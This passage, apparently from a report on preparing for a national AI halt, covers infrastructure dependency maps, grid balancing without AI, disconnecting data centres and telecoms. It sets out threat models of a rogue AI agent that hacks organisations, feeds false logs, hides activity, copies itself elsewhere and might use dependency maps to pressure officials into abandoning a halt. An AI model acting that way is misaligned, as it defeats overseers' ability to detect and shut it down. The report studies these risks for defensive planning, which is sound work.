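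The European Union comes closest to having those columns, though only for finance. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, firms must also list the subcontractors involved and state how hard each supplier would be to replace. In November 2025, European supervisors used the registers to name 19 critical suppliers, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. But the standard form, which dates from 2024, has no category for AI among its 19 types of service. A hosted model may be listed as "software as a service", the same category as a payroll system. And a bank that can switch from one model supplier to another may record its supplier as easy to replace, even though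 a halt to AI could shut down both.

### How maps go wrong

An operator can fill in every form honestly and still leave out much of its AI. Shelby notes that AI often arrives inside a purchased product, below the level at which a firm catalogues its services. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Several said that AI features had appeared in their business software without review, and one said that vendors "were effectively turning [features] on".

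An operator can depend on AI through its suppliers' suppliers. In the diesel case, the phone company buys fuel from a distributor, which buys scheduling software, whose maker buys access to a model. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, including its data sources, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. No phone company can trace that whole chain from its own records, but it can use the fuel contract to require the distributor to say which deliveries would stop if hosted AI stopped, and to ask its own suppliers the same question.

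Even a correct answer goes out of date. The provider of a hosted model can change the version without notice, as Shelby points out, and a software vendor can move a function from a small local model to a hosted one in a routine update. The operator's screen may look the same after either change. A map therefore needs a date on every entry and a fresh check after each major update. The best check is to block the connection to the outside model on a test system and see what stops.

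Only one of the 27 Australian organisations reported no unofficial use of AI by staff, and it had blocked unapproved tools early. Some interviewees put unofficial use at 80 or 90 percent of staff. Most of it consisted of drafting documents, looking things up and getting help with code, and nobody reported unofficial agents, so losing these tools in a halt would probably not disrupt physical equipment such as pumps. But the users included administrators with wide access to systems, and at one organisation staff had built their own tools for searching documents before management knew. Senior managers are also badly placed to count what their staff hide from them. Monitoring can help with this. One organisation's software for catching data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, and a planner could use similar records to see which teams would be affected first by losing an outside model.

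The most serious error is to record a use without testing its fallback, or to record a fallback that no longer exists. Shelby gives the example of a firm that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine learning model. If the firm then retires the rules, the register may still list "revert to rules" as the fallback, even though nobody has kept them up to date. Shelby calls such a fallback fictional. "Manual operation" is also fictional if the people who did the job have left. On the graph, a fictional fallback makes a link that requires the AI look like a harmless "either", so the planner's list omits a loop that still exists. Planners should leave a fallback off the map until the operator has shown that it works.

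### The attacker's copy

A complete map would also help anyone who wanted to do harm. Barrère and colleagues built their graph method to find the easiest set of components to disable that would stop a chosen system. Their program does this in seconds for networks of thousands of nodes. Defenders can use the result to decide what to protect, but an attacker could use it to choose targets. A national map with endurance times would also show how long each target's reserves last. If the map sits on a server that the AI being halted can reach, the AI might read it and learn which disruptions would make officials abandon the halt.

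The operators' maps have to be combined, because the diesel loop runs through four companies and none of them can see it alone. A better compromise than keeping the maps separate is for operators to send a small central team only what it needs to find loops: the names of the services and models they depend on, whether each link is "both" or "either", and the endurance times. The operators can keep site addresses, network diagrams and passwords to themselves. The team can work on computers with no outside connection and keep a printed copy of the combined map, which it would also want during a halt.

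Secrecy also offers limited protection. Idaho National Laboratory built its survey entirely from public sources, and an attacker could do the same. Leaving the dependencies unmapped would hurt planners more than attackers, because a planner has to find every circular dependency that would obstruct the shutdown, while an attacker needs only one weak point.

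## Running the electricity grid without AI

Almost everything on a dependency map ultimately depends on the electricity grid, so an AI halt that stopped grid operators from doing their job would undo most other preparations. On present evidence, a halt would not stop them. Machine learning mostly helps operators predict what the grid will need, while physics, fixed rules and conventional software keep supply and demand in balance. That could change as grids come to rely on millions of small batteries and electric cars.

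### Balancing, from milliseconds to days

Power lines store almost no energy, so at every moment power stations have to produce as much as customers use. The frequency of the current shows whether supply matches demand. In North America the current alternates 60 times a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

| What keeps the balance | When it acts | Method today |
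|---|---|---|
| Inertia of spinning machines | At once | Physics |
| Protection relays | Within a fraction of a second of a fault | Fixed rules |
| Generator governors | Within seconds | Fixed rules |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | Fixed formula |
| Economic dispatch | Every few minutes | Conventional optimisation |
| Unit scheduling | Hours to days ahead | Conventional optimisation |
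| Forecasts | Minutes to days ahead | Statistics and, increasingly, machine learning |

Suppose a grid is supplying 60 gigawatts (GW) when a 1.2 GW power station fails. The heavy spinning parts of the other power stations slow down slightly and give up some of their energy of motion, which fills the gap for a moment. Engineers call this inertia. The frequency starts to fall at this rate:

df/dt = (ΔP × f₀) / (2 × H × S)

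Here ΔP is the missing power, f₀ is the normal frequency and S is the capacity of the plants still running. H is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. If H is 4 seconds and S is 60 GW, the frequency falls by 0.15 Hz a second. With no other response, it would reach 59.3 Hz in less than five seconds, and at that frequency relays in Texas start disconnecting customers automatically.

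Governors, which are controllers on generators, prevent that by letting in more steam or water when the machine slows down. With a common setting, a 5% fall in frequency would move a generator through its whole output range, so a 600 MW machine adds 20 MW when the frequency drops by 0.1 Hz. If plants with a third of the running capacity respond and have room to increase, they replace the missing 1.2 GW once the frequency has fallen by 0.18 Hz, and it settles at 59.82 Hz.

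A control-centre program called automatic generation control brings it back to 60. Every few seconds the program calculates the area control error:

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + b × (f − 60)

The factor b is a fixed number of megawatts per hertz. A negative result means the region is producing too little power, and the program signals selected plants to increase output. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory report by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, found that researchers have studied reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for this task, but that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous AI control.

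The plants that happened to respond may be expensive to run, so economic dispatch reassigns output among plants every few minutes. A conventional solver searches for the cheapest set of plant outputs that meets demand without overloading any power line. Unit commitment, which schedules when each plant will run, happens earlier because some plants need many hours to start. For a hundred plants over 24 hours, the solver has to make 2,400 yes-or-no choices, one for each plant in each hour.

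AI may take over some of this work. EPRI, an electricity research institute, ran a contest from November to March in which entrants' AI models tried to schedule power plants using data from the Irish grid (*View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026*, 2026). EPRI wanted to find out whether AI could do these calculations faster and still get accurate results, which suggests that control rooms do not yet depend on AI for them.

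Protection relays work separately. Each one measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. Engineers choose the settings in advance. EPRI is experimenting with AI agents that test and update these settings, so AI may have chosen some of them by the time of a halt. Those relays would keep working, but engineers would need longer to revise the settings if the grid changed.

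### What operators would lose

The dispatch and scheduling software uses demand forecasts, and machine learning has gone furthest in forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that the Texas grid operator uses. One predicts how much charge the state's grid batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both update hourly and forecast up to a week ahead. They average the predictions of seven fairly simple kinds of model, and a neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

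A halt on hosted frontier models would leave these tools running, because they are narrow models that run inside ERCOT. Security rules also limit what the operator can move to the cloud. If a halt covered all machine learning, the dispatch software would still run, but its operators would know less about when the batteries will run out.

ERCOT was also developing a machine learning tool to catch faulty market prices. In August 2025 it still used fixed rules, which had let some errors go unnoticed for more than six months. The rules would still work during a halt, provided ERCOT keeps them up to date after the new tool arrives. ERCOT also lists language models that recommend emergency actions, such as disconnecting customers, as a potential use. If operators came to rely on that advice, a halt could leave them without it during an emergency.

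California has gone further with language models. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) processes hundreds of outages a day, including requests from companies that want to take equipment out of service. Staff read each report, find the relevant records and calculate the effect on the grid. OATI, a software company, announced a pilot of an assistant called Genie to help them. Latitude Media reported in July 2025 that CAISO's operators were testing four AI agents one at a time, including one that picks out keywords in the reports and another that finds similar past outages. OATI aimed to make Genie available in CAISO's outage software that December, but that target is weak evidence that operators rely on it today.

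Genie runs in the vendor's own data centres, so a halt on AI data centres could stop it even if a halt on frontier models did not. CAISO's staff would go back to reading the reports themselves, and could postpone routine maintenance so that there are fewer to read.

It can be hard to tell whether a halt on AI would stop a particular tool. For example, EPRI's prototype aLLarMa answers operators' questions about grid alarms in plain English. A utility can run it on a laptop with a downloaded model and no internet connection, or connect it to a hosted frontier model. A halt on hosted models would stop only the connected version, though both versions do the same job for the operator.

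Other tools could be off for months without affecting the current electricity supply. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, uses a Google tool called HyperQ to check applications from new power plants, its strategy chief says in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026). Without HyperQ, staff would check the paperwork more slowly and new plants might connect later. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and MIT are also working on machine learning for connection planning. The Southwest Power Pool, another US operator, planned to keep its conventional study process available alongside an AI tool that might cut study times by up to 80%. That would give it a fallback its engineers already know how to use.

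Some AI acts on the grid without waiting for an operator. Stewart and colleagues describe a system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to spot failing transformers and reroute power around problems. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages. During a halt, such problems would cause unpleasant but local outages that lasted until a dispatcher or repair crew stepped in.

Losing wildfire detection could be more dangerous. Utilities in places such as California use sensors and AI to spot fire risks near power lines, and may shut off a line after a warning. On a dry, windy day during a halt, a utility would have to leave lines on with less warning or cut off more customers as a precaution. Customers might also struggle to find out what was happening. The British supplier Octopus Energy has used a chatbot to handle 44% of its customer enquiries, the work of 250 people, and a halt could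 remove it just as worried customers started calling.

The Idaho team rated the consequences of AI going wrong and of doing without it. They put autonomous grid control, in which AI adjusts protection settings in real time, in the highest of four classes for AI failure, but rated going without it as only a moderate problem. Fault detection was the only example for which they rated the absence of AI as high-consequence, because outages could grow and fallen lines could go unnoticed for longer. They rated predictive maintenance lowest on both scales.

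These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the second set compares using AI with not adopting it. Losing a tool overnight can be worse than never having had it if the fallback has since lapsed.

Grid operators have been fairly consistent in public about AI's limits. PJM's *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight", and Khan wrote in October 2026 that PJM was not talking about running the grid autonomously. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. Stewart and colleagues repeat NERC's warning that people often assume AI reasons as they do, which can lead an operator to misjudge its advice.

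*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities are not using AI more widely because its outputs are uneven and nobody can audit them. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done. But *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Energy Department is paying for AI tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time. A 2025 assessment of whether the grid can run without AI may therefore need redoing before anyone relies on it in a plan to halt AI.

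### The price of a worse forecast

Suppose the forecasts for the 60 GW grid are usually wrong by 2%, or 1.2 GW. If a halt removes the best models and the error rises to 4%, or 2.4 GW, the operator needs another 1.2 GW of reserves, which are plants, batteries or willing customers that can respond at short notice. That is as much power as the failed power station supplied in the earlier example.

Reserves are cheap when they are plentiful. At an assumed price of $10 an hour for each megawatt on standby, the extra 1.2 GW costs $12,000 an hour, or about $4 million over two weeks. Buying the power itself in an emergency costs far more. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, said a one-degree error in the weather forecast can change its demand by about 100 MW and cost up to $100,000 an hour, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. At that rate, a 1.2 GW shortfall would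 cost up to $1.2 million an hour. Santee Cooper was announcing a deal for Google's AI weather forecasts at the time, so it had a reason to quote a high figure.

Grid operators can't buy more power when nobody has any to spare. Let C be the capacity that can be running in time, D the forecast demand and R the reserve for sudden breakdowns. The grid can then meet demand up to C − D − R above the forecast. On a hot day with C at 65 GW, D at 60 GW and R at 3 GW, that margin is 2 GW. It covers a forecast error of 1.2 GW, but an error of 2.4 GW leaves the grid 0.4 GW short.

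The operator could import power, pay factories to stop, or use some of the breakdown reserve and hope no large plant fails. If that isn't enough, utilities have to disconnect 400 MW of customers, less than 1% of demand, and rotate the outages between neighbourhoods. On a mild day with 75 GW available, the same error would only cost money. If officials can choose when to start the halt, they should avoid a heatwave.

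Even 1.2 GW may be too little, because reserves have to cover bad hours as well as typical ones. If the errors follow a bell curve and the percentages are its standard deviation, reserves must be twice the typical error to cover about 98% of hours. The requirement then rises from 2.4 GW to 4.8 GW, and the hot day has too little margin even before the halt.

The doubled error is an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one for demand over the next day or two. Utilities were forecasting demand with ordinary statistics long before they adopted machine learning. The Idaho report cites one study in which machine learning forecasts, combined with live sensor data, cut imbalances on the grid by up to 30%. A gain of that size is useful, but it doesn't suggest that forecasting would fail without AI. Google's energy director told reporters that physics-based weather forecasts do "a pretty good job"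 for 24 to 48 hours and get much worse after that. Losing AI weather models would therefore do more harm to decisions about plants that need several days' notice than to decisions for the next day or two.

The halt would also change electricity demand. Data centres would suddenly use much less electricity, and businesses might close or send staff home. ERCOT's model of large customers was trained on past behaviour, with no example of a national AI halt, so it could be badly wrong even if the order allowed it to keep running. An experienced forecaster could at least use a spreadsheet to subtract the data centres' lost demand from the forecast.

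### Telephones, spreadsheets and crews in vans

Stewart and colleagues recommend that every AI system on the grid have an off-switch and that operators be able to return smoothly to manual or traditional control. Operators can return to several older methods, but each protects against a different loss.

A backup control centre lets staff carry on after a fire or flood at the main one. NERC's standards require large operators to have one working within two hours. It is usually little help in an AI halt because it runs the same software as the main centre, so both would lose the same forecasts. It is more useful to have a forecaster take demand from a recent similar day and adjust it for temperature, which needs only records and a weather report.

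Operators can also dispatch power stations by telephone. They would need to do this only if the halt also disabled conventional software, perhaps because it shared a data centre with AI. ERCOT's grid has about 1,250 generating units. If ten operators spent two minutes on each call, they would need more than four hours to reach them all, while the software sends new instructions every five minutes. They could reach the hundred largest units in 20 minutes and let automatic generation control handle smaller changes. Telephone dispatch works only if the control room and the power stations still have a working phone line.

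The last resort is manual load shedding, in which operators order utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. In February 2021, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered as much as 20 GW of cuts during a winter storm. The grid did not collapse, but many utilities could not rotate the outages because too many of their remaining circuits served hospitals and other essential sites. Some homes had no power for days, which put people in serious danger.

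The best-known return to manual switching followed a cyberattack in Ukraine on December 23, 2015. Attackers took control of operators' computers at three regional electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies operated with reduced automation for months.

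The Ukrainian crews managed without remote control, which is more basic to running a grid than forecasting. But the attack hit companies that deliver power locally, and the national operator could still balance supply and demand. The blackout was also short and regional, whereas in a national halt every utility might need extra staff at once and for weeks. The Ukrainian crews had equipment with manual controls and knew how to use it. A utility that has automated more of its network may have fewer people who can operate it by hand.

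These cases support the conclusion that a grid with large power stations, spare capacity and experienced staff can almost certainly run without today's AI, though it would cost more and have a higher risk of outages. The conclusion becomes less certain as the number of things to control grows.

### A million batteries

Control room staff can phone a hundred power stations, but a thousand dispatchers each calling one home battery owner a minute would need almost 17 hours to reach a million of them. Software coordinates these batteries instead. Stewart and colleagues list commercial products that use AI to coordinate batteries, solar panels and other small equipment, and they argue that as complexity grows, human reasoning alone will eventually not be enough for real-time control.

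How the devices behave after losing their instructions matters more than whether people can replace them. Suppose a million home batteries are each supplying 5 kilowatts during the evening peak, or 5 GW in total. If they all stop when the coordinating software disappears, the grid loses more than the 3 GW held in reserve for breakdowns in the earlier example. Governors would respond, and relays might start disconnecting customers. If the batteries instead follow their last schedule for a few hours, operators have time to start other plants.

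Electric cars create the opposite problem. A million cars charging at once at 7 kW draw 7 GW. If each needs two hours and software spreads them evenly over an eight-hour night, they draw 1.75 GW. Without the software, they might all start when their owners get home, or at midnight when a cheap tariff begins. A random delay in each charger would smooth the sudden jump, and Britain already requires one in new home chargers. Longer delays, set by a timer in each charger, can spread the charging over the whole night without AI.

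Solar inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, can respond to voltage and frequency using rules stored in the device. This requires no central instructions, so a halt would not affect it. But some equipment is getting its own AI. The meter company Itron is adding Nvidia hardware to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that models can run in the meter and forecast local demand or help control voltage. These models would keep working through a halt on data centres. An order against all machine learning would cover them, but switching them off could require updating the software on every meter during the emergency.

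Utilities can coordinate devices without machine learning. In several countries, they have switched water heaters on and off for decades by sending signals through the power lines. This method is crude because it treats thousands of homes alike, but it can reduce demand quickly without a model or an internet connection. For newer devices, a grid operator can ask the manufacturer to disconnect a test group from its control service during the evening peak and measure what the batteries and chargers do next.

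## Cutting power to AI data centres

A halt would deprive the grid of some forecasts and some of its biggest customers. The data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, can draw about 4,250 MW, according to figures from the local utility, Dominion, that accompany Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). That is more than three times the output of the failed power station in the earlier example. If a halt removed that much demand within seconds, the grid would have far too much power. Cutting the supply may also fail to force a halt, because large data centres usually have their own generators.

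### When demand disappears

Lost demand makes the frequency rise until governors reduce the power stations' output. A simple formula estimates how far the frequency moves before it settles:

Δf ≈ ΔP / β

Here ΔP is the lost demand and β is the grid's frequency response, the megawatts of imbalance it corrects per hertz of change. On a grid with a response of 10,000 MW per hertz, losing 3,000 MW of demand raises the frequency by 3,000 / 10,000 = 0.3 Hz, from 60 Hz to 60.3 Hz.

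The Eastern Interconnection, the shared grid that covers most of the eastern United States and part of Canada, resists changes in frequency much more strongly. In July 2024 it lost about 1,500 MW of data centre demand, and its frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, 0.047 Hz above the standard 60 Hz. That implies a response of about 32,000 MW per hertz (1,500 / 0.047), so a 3,000 MW loss would raise the frequency by only 0.09 Hz.

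A larger loss of load in July 2026 provides a check. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW left the grid in a first wave, and a second wave brought the total to about 3,800 MW. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, but PJM's and Dominion's timelines differ on whether the peak came before or after the second wave. The implied response is 32,000 MW per hertz if it came before and 41,000 if it came after. Both figures are rough because they use the peak frequency instead of the level where it settled, and assume that the frequency started at exactly 60 Hz.

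Neither rise was dangerous. Under NERC's standard for generator protection, eastern power stations should stay connected below 60.5 Hz. At 32,000 MW per hertz, the grid would have to lose 16,000 MW of demand at once to reach that frequency, more than twice what Dominion's four main clusters of data centres can draw.

A national halt could still come close if it switched off data centres across the whole interconnection in the same minute. The formula also assumes that power stations can reduce their output. In the POWER commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that generators already at their minimum output can't go lower. Many could be near that minimum on a mild night.

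Voltage is a more local problem and probably more urgent. A heavily loaded power line loses some voltage along its length, so utilities use capacitor banks to raise it. If the load disappears while the capacitors are still connected, the voltage near the data centres can rise enough to damage equipment or make protective devices disconnect it. The grid may then lose a generator that it needs again a few minutes later, or lose another data centre, which adds to the surplus.

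### Three losses in Virginia

This has already happened by accident. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Utilities set such lines to reconnect automatically, since many faults last only a moment. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another voltage dip, and nearby customers had six in 82 seconds.

According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the data centres' own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected them from the grid, and the line's protection worked properly. Some data centres had controls that count voltage dips and switch the building to backup power, typically after three within a minute. Someone then has to reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW of the 1,500 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. The voltage rose to 7% above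 normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it.

A similar event followed on February 17, 2025. PJM estimates the loss at about 1,500 MW. Utility Dive reports a NERC figure of 1,800 MW for what appears to be the same event.

The biggest loss came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, after part of a 230-kilovolt line pulled loose. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which led data centres drawing another 1,099 MW to switch too. PJM and Dominion put the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures and nearly 4% of PJM's demand at the time.

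Much of the surplus flowed into neighbouring grids, raising PJM's exports by about 3,200 MW in half a minute. Sensors picked up voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago, according to *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026). PJM turned down power stations and was back within its balancing limit in nine minutes. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour, and PJM found no significant effect on reliability.

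The grid absorbed the unexpected loss of almost 4 GW, which is fairly good news for anyone planning a halt. The second wave is worrying because a halt that disconnects one group of data centres could push others off the grid, including some that officials meant to spare. Those data centres would keep running on their generators, but they would burn diesel that other services might need.

### NERC's alert

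NERC issued an alert about large computing loads on May 4, 2026, eleven weeks before the biggest of these losses. It was a Level 3 alert, the most serious kind, and only the third in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC issued it because data centres' demand can drop or swing within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

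The alert itself, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators:

1. Collect the data needed to model each data centre.
2. Study what happens if many of them drop off together.
3. Repeat the studies when a data centre grows, changes its settings or takes on a different kind of work.
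4. Test new data centres when they connect.
5. Stop ordinary faults from cutting off customers, and help data centres stay connected through them.
6. Install recorders that capture what each site does during a disturbance.
7. Set up communications with data centres and use them to give instructions.

Utilities had to report on their progress by August 3, but NERC can't penalise them for not taking the actions. An earlier survey showed that most utilities lacked adequate procedures for these loads.

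NERC wrote the alert with accidents in mind, but much of it would help with a halt. A grid operator who can phone every large data centre can ask them to shut down one after another. Anyone planning a halt also needs to know how fast each site's demand can fall and how the site switches to and from backup power, and the modelling data include both.

In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals in November. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC's would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's first standards won't require data centres to stay connected through brief faults, but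 it expects to add that requirement in 2027. Texas has had its own version since August. Such a rule should make a second wave of disconnections less likely during a halt, because the data centres that officials want to spare would tolerate more disturbance before leaving the grid.

### Backup power keeps the computers running

The data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid to keep their computers running. When the voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, takes over at once. If the problem lasts, the batteries power the building until diesel generators start. Some sites use a heavy flywheel instead of batteries. Savalia writes in POWER that during the switch to backup power the building "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

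Cutting a data centre's grid power can remove its demand from the grid without stopping its AI, which can run on backup generators until the fuel is gone. The grid's frequency and voltage still jump by the full amount immediately. Suppose a site holds 48 hours of diesel and officials cut its grid power at noon on Monday. The computers would stop at noon on Wednesday, or later if a tanker delivers more fuel. An official who looked only at the utility's meter would see demand fall to zero on Monday and could easily conclude that the shutdown had worked.

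US emergency procedures for power shortages deliberately rely on data centres' backup generators. On July 2, 2026, PJM warned large customers that they might have to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes, though ReliabilityFirst reports that PJM never gave the instruction. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reports that a federal emergency order covered the use of those generators during another hot spell that month. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a further order in October that allowed large customers to be directed to backup power. These procedures free electricity for other customers, so a government that used them to halt AI would take the data centres off the grid but leave the AI running on backup power.

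### The Brown University ladder

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, examine whether US authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting its electricity. They put a grid cut at the top of a ladder of six responses, as the costliest and least precise:

1. The developer, or the company using the AI, detects the problem. This fails if the AI hides its activity or nobody is watching closely enough.
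2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the AI from the network and cancels its passwords and other credentials. The AI may hold some that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on computers that the developer doesn't control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time.
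5. Authorities force network companies to disconnect the facility. They have to reach many private companies, a single missed connection defeats the attempt, and their legal powers are untested or a poor fit.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the grid supply. Backup power may keep the facility running, or the AI may have access to computers abroad.

The main example is a moderately dangerous system at a known location. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer doesn't control the adapted copy and so can't simply switch it off.

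Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough in a case like this. They see going to court as the realistic way to force a shutdown, and cutting grid power as "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the laws governing the grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away. The agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court ruled.

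The finding is narrower than the white paper's title suggests. It covers only US authority, and the white paper acknowledges that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake, and that cutting power probably won't work on an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can find it and issue an order. That leaves cases where the threat is less extreme and the agent can't move that fast. Such cases are plausible, and the July attack on Hugging Face suggests that an agent can do a good deal of damage in them.

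A new law would solve only part of the problem, because backup generators would still start after a legal cut and officials would still have to find the right building. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. Some may be left off NERC's new register because they fall below its proposed 50 MW threshold.

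### Three ways to switch off a data centre

| Method | What it needs | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Operators stop the computation | Willing operators who can reach every server running the AI | Power use stays high, or the AI is still active on the network |
| Staged disconnection, with the grid operator warned | A list of sites, working communications and someone at each site to stop the backup power | The grid meter reads zero but the generators are running |
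| Sudden cut from outside | Legal authority, the right location and control of the backup power | Generators start, and voltage or frequency jumps; other data centres may leave the grid |

Stopping the computation is the best choice when the operators will cooperate and still control their machines. They can leave the ordinary servers, the cooling and the building's security systems on. But Axios notes that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so it can't be shut down by unplugging just one.

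This method can still disturb the grid, because a server that stops computing draws much less power. If thousands stop together, the effect on the grid is similar to cutting their power. OpenAI told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If several companies had such procedures and the same event triggered them all, demand could fall by gigawatts before anyone had warned the grid operator. The companies could avoid this by stopping servers in batches over several minutes and sending the operator an automatic warning at the start.

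A gradual shutdown need not take long. In July 2026 PJM dealt with a 3,800 MW surplus in nine minutes, or roughly 400 MW a minute. At that pace, Dominion's four main clusters, which can draw about 7,300 MW, could be disconnected in less than 20 minutes. PJM might have to go more slowly on a night when its power stations were already near their minimum output, so it should set the pace at the time.

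If officials know which site is dangerous, they should switch it off first and stagger only the shutdown of the others. Cutting power to a single 300 MW site would change the Eastern Interconnection's frequency by about 0.01 Hz, which is too little to justify waiting, although the grid operator should still check the local voltage. The disturbance matters mainly when many sites are shut down, which is another reason it helps to know whose model is responsible.

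Leaving a data centre on the grid while its operators shut down the AI also lets officials check the shutdown against the utility's meter. The meter doesn't depend on the AI company's software, which could be showing false logs. If the site normally draws 300 MW and still draws 290 MW after the operators report success, something is wrong. Cutting the grid supply too early removes this check, because the meter then reads zero even if the computers are still running on backup power. The check works less well where AI shares a building with other computing, and officials would need to know beforehand how much power the other servers use.

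If the meter shows that the AI is still running, or the operator refuses to act, officials can disconnect the data centre from the grid. They should warn the grid operator and have people at the site who can shut down the batteries and generators safely. Otherwise the data centre may switch to its generators and keep running.

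## Keeping communications working without AI

The crew at a data centre's generators needs a working network to be told when to stop them, and the officials who gave the order need one to hear that the generators are off. Phone companies have begun using AI to help run their networks, but present evidence suggests that most calls and data would keep flowing when a shutdown began. Repairs would be slower, and the network would handle surges in traffic less well. Judging by past outages, a more familiar danger is that the people who repair a network often depend on it themselves.

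### From the order to the switch

Suppose the US government orders an AI company to stop its models, which run in a data centre the company rents. The order might take this invented route:

1. An official calls the company's duty officer over the public phone network. The officer calls back on a number agreed beforehand, which proves that the order is real and has arrived.
2. The duty officer gathers engineers through the company's chat and video tools, which often run on rented cloud servers. The engineers reply with a list of the models and sites they will stop.
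3. The engineers send commands over the internet or a private fibre network to the data centre's management network, which controls the servers. The servers send back their status.
4. If some servers don't respond, the duty officer phones the data centre's control room, which reaches a technician by mobile phone or handheld radio. The technician reports when the servers, batteries and generators are off.
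5. The official phones the utility for the site's power reading and compares it with the company's report.

The order and its confirmations cross at least five networks with several owners. If the official hears nothing after the first call, the company may be refusing to act, or it may have obeyed and then lost its own phone service. An official who guesses wrong could cut the power to a company that has complied, or leave a dangerous model running.

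The engineers can also cut themselves off. If their chat tool or login system runs in the data centre they are shutting down, they lose it partway through the job. AWS customers had a similar problem in October 2025, when the outage that broke their services also stopped them from opening support cases.

### What AI does for a phone company

A mobile network has masts and antennas, called the radio access network, and a core of routers and servers that identifies customers and directs their calls and data. Fibre cables usually join the two. Operators use AI for four main jobs:

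- Fault detection. A single broken cable can set off thousands of alarms, and AI groups them and suggests a cause.
- Traffic and radio tuning. Software adjusts the antennas' angle and power, and decides when a moving phone should switch masts.
- Energy saving. Software puts spare radio equipment to sleep when few people are using it.
- Automatic repair. Software restarts a failed component, moves traffic elsewhere or reverses a bad change.

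TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that the US operator Verizon is installing an Ericsson controller nationwide to run small AI programs that tune its radio network. One program already handles a type of switching between radio technologies that used to need manual work. The industry is also deploying AI agents to study network data, find faults and recommend actions. According to Pearce's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026), letting them act without people is still a longer-term ambition.

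As on the grid, a halt on hosted frontier models would stop an agent that sends each alarm to one of them, but a narrow tuning model on the operator's own servers would keep running.

### How autonomous the networks are

TM Forum, an industry alliance, grades autonomy from 0 to 5 by how much of five jobs the software does: noticing what is happening, working out why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. The last column of this table assumes that the software is AI and that the halt covers it.

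| Level | Who runs the network | What a halt removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, with monitoring tools | Little or nothing |
| 1 | People, while software does repetitive tasks they have set up | Help with those tasks |
| 2 | Software runs some routines on particular equipment | Some tuning |
| 3 | Software notices changes and adjusts parts of the network within set limits | Most tuning in those parts |
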